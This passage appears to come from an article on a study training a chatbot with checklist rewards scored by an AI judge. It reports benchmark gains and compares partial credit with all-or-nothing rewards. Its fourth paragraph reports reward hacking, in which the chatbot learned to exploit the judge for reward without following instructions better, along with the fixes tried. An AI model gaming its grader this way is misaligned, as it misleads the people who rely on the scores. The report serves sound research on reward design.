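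The team tested the trained chatbot on two existing benchmarks and on its own, AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 conversations with human-written checklists. On AdvancedIF, a response counts only if it meets every requirement. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: several requirements in one request | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF: requirements from earlier in the conversation | 51.0 | 56.4 |
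| AdvancedIF: system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| MultiChallenge: long conversations | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval: software-checked instructions | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The clearest gains come from the tests that o3-mini judged. That model was not the judge used in training, so the chatbot is less likely to have merely learned one judge's quirks, but two language models can share blind spots. IFEval avoids this problem because software checks the answers. It showed almost no gain, though a score of 90% left little room for one.

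He and colleagues also tried partial credit, with a reward equal to the share of requirements met. A response that met seven of eight would earn 0.875 instead of nothing. Partial credit led to an average score of 53.6% on AdvancedIF, compared with 58.1% for the all-or-nothing reward, but the benchmark itself gives no partial credit, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit did better on requirements from earlier in the conversation (64.4% against 56.4%) but much worse on single requests (49.8% against 66.4%), where the chatbot ended up below its starting level.

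Reward hacking still occurred with checklists. In early runs, the chatbot learned to exploit the judge and earn rewards without following instructions better. He et al. report that fine-tuning the judge made this less common, and that adding two checks to every list stopped it in their experiments. Their evidence is a comparison of example responses, not a count of how often it happened.

Violations that the judge fails to notice are harder to deal with. By a rough estimate, Gemini-3-Pro missed two in five broken requirements on IF-RewardBench. If a judge with that miss rate raises no false alarms, a response that breaks one requirement still earns the full reward 40% of the time. If the judge misses some kinds of violation much more often than others, training will do little to discourage those kinds, however strict the reward is.
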